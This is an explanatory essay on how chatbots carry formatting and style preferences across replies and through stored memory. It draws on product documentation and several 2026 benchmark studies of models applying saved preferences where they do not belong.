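If a chatbot goes back to long replies after a user asks for short ones, this can burden a blind user far more than someone who can skim. In *Say It My Way* (2026), 11 blind people used Be My AI, an app that describes photos. In the interactions they recorded in everyday life, the median user input was 10 words and the median reply was 160. The app didn't let them send a question with the first photo, and six of them considered this a serious limitation because they often had to sit through a long description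 before reaching what they needed.

Even for one person, the harm done by an unwanted action or by a failure to help may vary with the situation. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built four simulated users, each with 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, including its tone and how much it explains. Of these 56 preferences, 18 differed between work and personal life. The researchers based the users on television characters, so the proportion is weak evidence about real people, but the pattern is believable. Horvitz also expected the harm to change from moment to moment. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and failing to help is worse when they are in a hurry.

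Developers would have trouble estimating C and D from complaints, because users may report one error more often than the other. Someone whose bullets disappear can ask for them again, which leaves a trace in the log. A bereaved user who gets a list may close the window without complaining. Suppose the two errors are equally bad, but users complain about half of the wrongly dropped forms and only a tenth of the wrongly kept ones. A developer who uses complaint rates to measure harm would set the threshold at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%, instead of 50%, and the model would keep far too many forms.

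The bias could be in the opposite direction in some groups, since a user who is tired of retyping may also give up. Often the log isn't enough to tell. *MonitrLLM* (2026) reports that researchers found failures in 45 of 194 conversations. In 11 of the 45, the user was clearly dissatisfied, but neither the transcript nor the user's own notes showed why.

The rule also treats each reply as a separate decision. If models imitate their own replies, wrongly keeping a list makes the next list more likely, so C should include some of the harm from later errors. Wrongly dropping a form can set a pattern too, but a user who misses it has a reason to ask again, which adds a new request to the history.

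### Asking the user

A model that is unsure can ask, and Horvitz included this as another option. LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked at middling ones and acted at high ones. To add questions to the rule, let Q be the cost of being asked, and assume that the answer removes all doubt. Asking is best when Q is less than both expected costs:

Q < p × D and Q < (1 − p) × C

If C and D are both 1 and Q is 0.2, the model should ask when p is between 20% and 80%. If Q is above 0.5, it should never ask. More generally, asking can be the best choice only if Q is less than CD ÷ (C + D), which is always less than both C and D. Few formatting questions pass that test. If the user can fix the wrong layout with one short message, a question that also takes one short message to answer saves nothing. But asking which language to use for the babysitter's note could easily be justified.

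Questions can also have a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

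People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. This happened even though 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. People were also more likely to accept a faulty paragraph if one of the questions had been about that part of the decision.

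The study can't show that the questions themselves made people less careful, because the answers also shaped the recommendations. A paragraph that matches a stated preference may seem more trustworthy whether or not anyone asked about that preference. The questions were also about hotels and apartments, which matter more than layout. Still, a user who has just chosen prose over bullets and gets good prose might be a little less likely to check its accuracy.

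### Announcing the form or changing it silently

The model can also make a choice and mention it, for example by ending a reply with "I've kept this in French, but I can switch to English". This takes the user a second to read and needs no answer. It also makes a wrong guess less harmful, because the user learns why the reply looks as it does and how to change it. Horvitz's principles include limiting the harm from poor guesses and giving users an easy way to stop an unwanted service. Mentioning the choice does both, and it would help the person who forgot asking for two-sentence answers on the train.

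Telling the user that an earlier format, style or persona is still in use also has drawbacks. A note at the end of every reply soon becomes clutter, and the user may have to delete it from text meant for someone else. The note also stays in the conversation history, so "I've kept this in French" could make the chatbot more likely to keep using French. It is probably enough to tell the user once, when the subject changes or the user returns after a long gap. No experiment seems to have compared telling the user about carryover with asking about it or saying nothing.

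Changing form without telling the user does no harm when the model is right to change, but it can confuse a user who was relying on the old form. Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, tested something similar with names for objects. After a pair had settled on a name, listeners took longer to find the object if the same partner suddenly used a different name. A newcomer using the different name didn't cause the same delay. The delay suggests that people look for a reason when a familiar partner breaks a habit.

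A new layout is usually less puzzling than a new name, because the user can see at once what the reply is about. A silent change probably matters more if the user was using the old layout for something. The bookseller was using the three-line format, so a model that has to drop it for an unusual item should say so. The bereaved user doesn't need bullets in a reply about their father, and a remark about formatting would only distract from the answer.

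## How stored standing preferences differ from carryover

A user who wants the same format in every chat can save that preference outside the conversation, and some chatbots also save preferences on their own. A saved preference can produce the same unwanted bullets as carryover, but the user can usually read, change and delete it.

### Where products keep standing preferences

Developers can put a preference in the system message. ChatGPT users can get a similar effect by entering custom instructions in the settings. These can be up to 1,500 characters long on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, changes apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones. By contrast, new instructions affect only new tasks in products from Mistral, a French AI company, according to its *Set custom instructions*.

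Claude has account-wide instructions and project instructions, which apply only to chats in one project, as Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* explains. On business plans, the organisation's owners can also add instructions of up to 3,000 characters that apply to everyone. If these call for formal English and an employee has asked for a casual tone, Claude should answer formally. According to Anthropic's *Set organization instructions*, only owners can view this text, so an employee who keeps getting formal replies can't look up the reason.

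ChatGPT also has a style setting with options such as Professional, Quirky and Cynical. It governs how the chatbot talks to the user, but OpenAI says that email drafts, code and résumés should follow the user's instructions and the context instead. Saved memories and requests made during a chat can also override the chosen style.

Automatic memory needs the least effort from the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories as details that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful. Claude saves topics as the user chats, including "communication preferences and working style", according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of a preference that Gemini can save when the user asks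 it to.

### One preference from request to deletion

Suppose a user writes "from now on, answer in plain sentences, no lists". The software doesn't have to determine that this should last if the user types it into the settings, but if they write it in a chat, the memory system has to identify it as worth keeping. Carryover involves no such decision, because the old request stays in the conversation history.

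The system writes down a standing preference. Claude keeps its memories in short files that the user can open and edit, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. ChatGPT's newer memory keeps a summary, which may omit details that the chatbot can still use. With carryover, the user can reread the old request in the conversation, but nothing shows that it still affects the replies.

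The system has to retrieve a stored preference to use it in a later chat, whereas carryover within a chat normally needs no search. Custom instructions apply to every chat, but memory can be more selective. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a reply. Gemini can draw on a user's emails and photos, which often far exceed what the model can read at once, so Google uses "context packing" to select and condense what seems useful.

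Users may see a label when a reply uses a stored preference, but carryover is not labeled. ChatGPT can list the memories and past chats that contributed to a reply, although the list may be incomplete. Gemini can show "Your saved info" below a reply, but Google warns that the label is occasionally wrong.

The biggest difference is how the influence ends. Deleting a chat ends carryover, but it doesn't necessarily delete a memory created from that chat in either ChatGPT or Claude. To fully remove a saved memory from ChatGPT, the user must delete both the memory and the chat in which they first shared the information.

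A stored preference can also cause carryover. If a saved preference for bullets shaped the first five replies in a chat, deleting it doesn't change those replies, and the model may keep imitating them. Similarly, a user can turn off Gemini's personalisation partway through a chat, but Google says on its help page that Gemini can still use the earlier parts of that chat as context.

### When a one-off request is saved as a preference

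A write error happens when a memory system saves a one-off request as a lasting preference. For example, it might save "compare these laptops in bullet points" as "prefers bullet points". Carryover would have ended when the user closed that chat, but the saved preference still applies a week later, when they open a new chat to write about their father and get bullets again.

The entry also no longer mentions laptops, so it doesn't show how widely the request was meant to apply. "Keep it short, I'm about to board" might likewise become "prefers short answers", which would still apply long after the flight. The entry alone gives a model no sign that the reason for the request has gone.

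Saving preferences during the chat makes it harder to avoid storing a one-off request as a standing preference. Saving immediately is useful for facts, because if a deadline moves in the morning, the next conversation will already have the new date. But the best evidence of whether a formatting request was meant to last is often the user's next message, which hasn't arrived yet. Claude's older memory updated its summary within 24 hours, so the update could take more of the conversation into account.

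Examples from OpenAI and Google show how a chatbot can form a memory from little evidence. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes a user who once said that they like Thai food, which ChatGPT may take into account when they ask about lunch. That is probably helpful, but it would be a mistake to treat one request for bullets the same way. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf. MediaPost adds that the user in this example was there because their son loves the game. Both examples concern tastes rather than the form of a reply.

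OpenAI's October 2026 rules are meant to prevent write errors, but a memory system can still misjudge a request. The small classifier described earlier wrongly flagged 5.5% of the messages that weren't standing instructions. That figure doesn't come from ChatGPT or Claude, but if a memory system saved one-off requests at the same rate, someone who made two such requests a week would have about six wrong entries after a year.

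A wrong entry may also reinforce itself. If "prefers bullet points" leads to bulleted replies in several new chats and the user doesn't object, the memory system could count that as confirmation.

ChatGPT can refer to past conversations as well as saved memories, so a one-off request for bullet points could influence a later chat even if it was never saved as a memory. This is an exception to the rule that carryover ends with the chat. Users can avoid both this carryover and having a request saved by mistake if they make playful or unusual requests in a temporary ChatGPT chat or an incognito Claude chat, neither of which adds to memory.

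Asking the user is also more worthwhile when a chatbot has memory. Suppose wrongly keeping a form and wrongly dropping it each do 1 unit of harm per reply, and asking a question does 0.6. By the rule given earlier, asking about a single reply is never worth it. But if a saved entry would affect 20 replies, either mistake could do 20 units of harm, and one question is worth asking if the probability that the user wants the preference saved is between 3% and 97%. Anthropic already shows a notice when Claude saves something on a sensitive topic, for users who have allowed this. A similar notice for preferences about form would let users catch a wrongly saved preference before the next chat.

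### Genuine preferences applied in the wrong place

An accurate memory can still spoil a reply through a read error, in which the model applies a genuine preference to a situation where it doesn't belong. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BenchPreS* with formal messages, such as a loan application or a letter to a tax agent. They created ten fictional users, each with about 152 stored details, including five preferences about the form of a reply, such as a humorous tone, emojis, bold text or a nickname.

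Each user was paired with 39 combinations of recipient and task, which gave 1,950 decisions about whether a preference belonged in the message. For a letter to a tax agent, for example, bold text was suitable but humour wasn't. A judge model then checked which preferences appeared in each message. The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models to use suitable preferences and leave out the others:

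| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Same, with the prompt | Suitable preferences applied | Same, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

In a study by Yoon and colleagues, models applied stored preferences to messages they didn't suit. One loan application opened with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models could list the stored preferences perfectly when asked, so they hadn't forgotten them. Emojis and nicknames appeared in unsuitable messages especially often. The researchers suggest that models treat such surface features as simple instructions to carry out, and they may treat bullets the same way.

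They conclude that models raise or lower their use of all preferences together instead of choosing among them. That fits the weakest model, Mistral 7B, which applied few preferences, suitable or unsuitable. It doesn't fit the four models in the table, which used suitable preferences about equally often but differed by 45 points on unsuitable ones. The large effect of one prompt also suggests that some models can choose fairly well but don't do so by default.

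These percentages probably overstate how often ordinary users would see such errors. Many of the preferences were extreme, such as writing like a comedian or formatting text as a school newsletter, and the researchers kept only cases that all three annotators agreed on. OpenAI's rule that a ChatGPT personality doesn't govern email drafts would prevent many of these errors if it also covered memories, but applied strictly, it would exclude the suitable bold text too.

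### Whether more capable models do worse

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, looked at everyday requests. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. For each request and preference, the model had to choose whether to ignore the preference, include it alongside general suggestions, or base the whole reply on it. The final test set contained 953 human-checked examples.

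When the right choice was to ignore a stored preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%. All four models had been told to judge whether the stored preferences applied.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, perhaps because they pay more attention to everything in their input. Their results only partly support this, because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. The results fit the conclusion better when models had to reject three to eight irrelevant preferences at once. Qwen2.5-7B rejected all of them in 12% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 8%, DeepSeek-V3 in 5% and GPT-5 in none. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and the newer GPT-5.2 was the most selective model in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

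A reminder to use memory selectively also didn't always help. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, it raised average error severity from 1.9 to 3.3 on a five-point scale. Feng and colleagues did better with a method that estimates how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference used. If that wording clearly differs from the real message, the preference probably doesn't apply. The method resolved about 80% of the commercial assistant's failures.

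A message may give fewer clues about whether a saved preference applies when the preference is about form. Someone who wants music for sleep gives a clue by mentioning sleep. Someone with a saved preference for bullets has no reason to mention bullets again, so their message would look much the same whether or not they wanted them. The model would have to rely on the subject and the user's situation instead.

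### Filtering memories by similarity

A system could avoid read errors by not showing the model irrelevant memories. But in tests using *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), memory systems often retrieved entries unrelated to the question. The benchmark has 1,700 questions based on long conversations with 20 users, and adding memory lowered the models' overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%.

On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory. Comparing memory systems is more informative, since a model without memories has none to misuse. Simple retrieval scored 77.6, while MemU, a more elaborate system that summarises information about the user, scored 38.0. MemU recalled facts better in a separate test, which suggests a tradeoff between recalling memories and not misusing them.

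Hu and colleagues also found that replies to different questions became more alike when the model had memory. GPT-4o-mini's variety score fell from 71.9 to between 54.0 and 63.3, depending on the system. This is a little like carryover across chats, but the score measures similarity of meaning and might miss a repeated layout.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a system filters memories more strictly. Each of the 200 main tests of irrelevant memories contained memories from one part of a user's life that could intrude on a question about another. Failure rates across 18 models ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, with a median of 53%. The researchers had searched for examples that caused failures and counted a test as failed if any of three replies was bad, so everyday rates should be lower.

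In a further experiment, the model saw only memories sufficiently similar to the question. At the strictest setting, intrusions fell from 50% to zero, but the model failed to make full use of helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. When another model chose the memories, intrusions fell only from 50% to 31%, and failures to make full use of helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%.

A strict filter would also tend to drop preferences about form, such as "no lists", for the same reason the topic search described earlier missed standing instructions. A looser filter might keep "prefers bullet points" because both the entry and the question mention writing.

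### Which uses of memory people prefer

The studies above mostly rely on researchers' judgements about where a preference belongs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked users themselves. Its 87 participants built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT accounts and compared pairs of replies to questions they had really asked. The same model wrote both replies, one with access to nine stored memories and one without. The instructions on when to use those memories varied:

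| Instruction | Preferred the reply with memory | Preferred the reply without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Participants saw only the pairs in which memory had changed the reply most, chosen from about 100 per participant. The table therefore doesn't show that memory is useless in ordinary chats, where it may often change little. The result also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's replies with memory (48.1% to 36.5%) but Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies without it (59.5% to 30.7%).

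When the researchers trained a model to predict these choices, the two strongest predictors were extra headings and greater length, both of which made people more likely to choose the reply with memory. The relevance of the memories came third. Some participants may therefore have preferred a reply more for its layout than for its use of their personal details.

Automatic judges chose replies with memory more often than people did. Among the pairs where participants had a clear preference, they chose the reply with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time, and a model designed to score replies chose it 81.1% of the time. A developer who trained a chatbot with such judges could end up rewarding it for using stored preferences that users would rather it ignored.

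### Does storage solve the problem of scope?

Storing a preference makes it easier to find and correct, but mostly moves the problem of scope into the memory system. The system must decide whether to save a request, and the model must decide whether the saved entry applies to each new message. An error in deciding what to save can affect many chats.

For preferences about form, saving too little seems better than saving too much, because users can ask again for a missing format more easily than they can trace an unwanted one to a saved entry. This argument is weaker for someone who uses a screen reader and has asked for no tables, because repeating the request in every chat would be a burden.

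The most direct improvement is to save the scope along with the preference. "Use bullet points when I compare products, and paragraphs for anything personal" guides the model much better than "prefers bullet points". A memory system could also keep the original request and its date, as in "asked for bullets in a laptop comparison on 3 March". The model could then judge the scope after seeing the new message, though the read errors above suggest it would still make mistakes.

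Projects are a simpler way to limit scope. A user could restrict a request for tables to a project about buying a house, and Claude keeps each project's memory separate from other chats. This works as long as everything in the project needs the same format. If the user writes there about a death in the family, the instruction to use tables still applies.

If an unwanted format, such as bullet points, appears even in a new chat, a ChatGPT user can check whether memory is responsible by sending the same message in a temporary chat with personalisation turned off. If the format disappears only there, the likely cause is a saved preference or a past chat.
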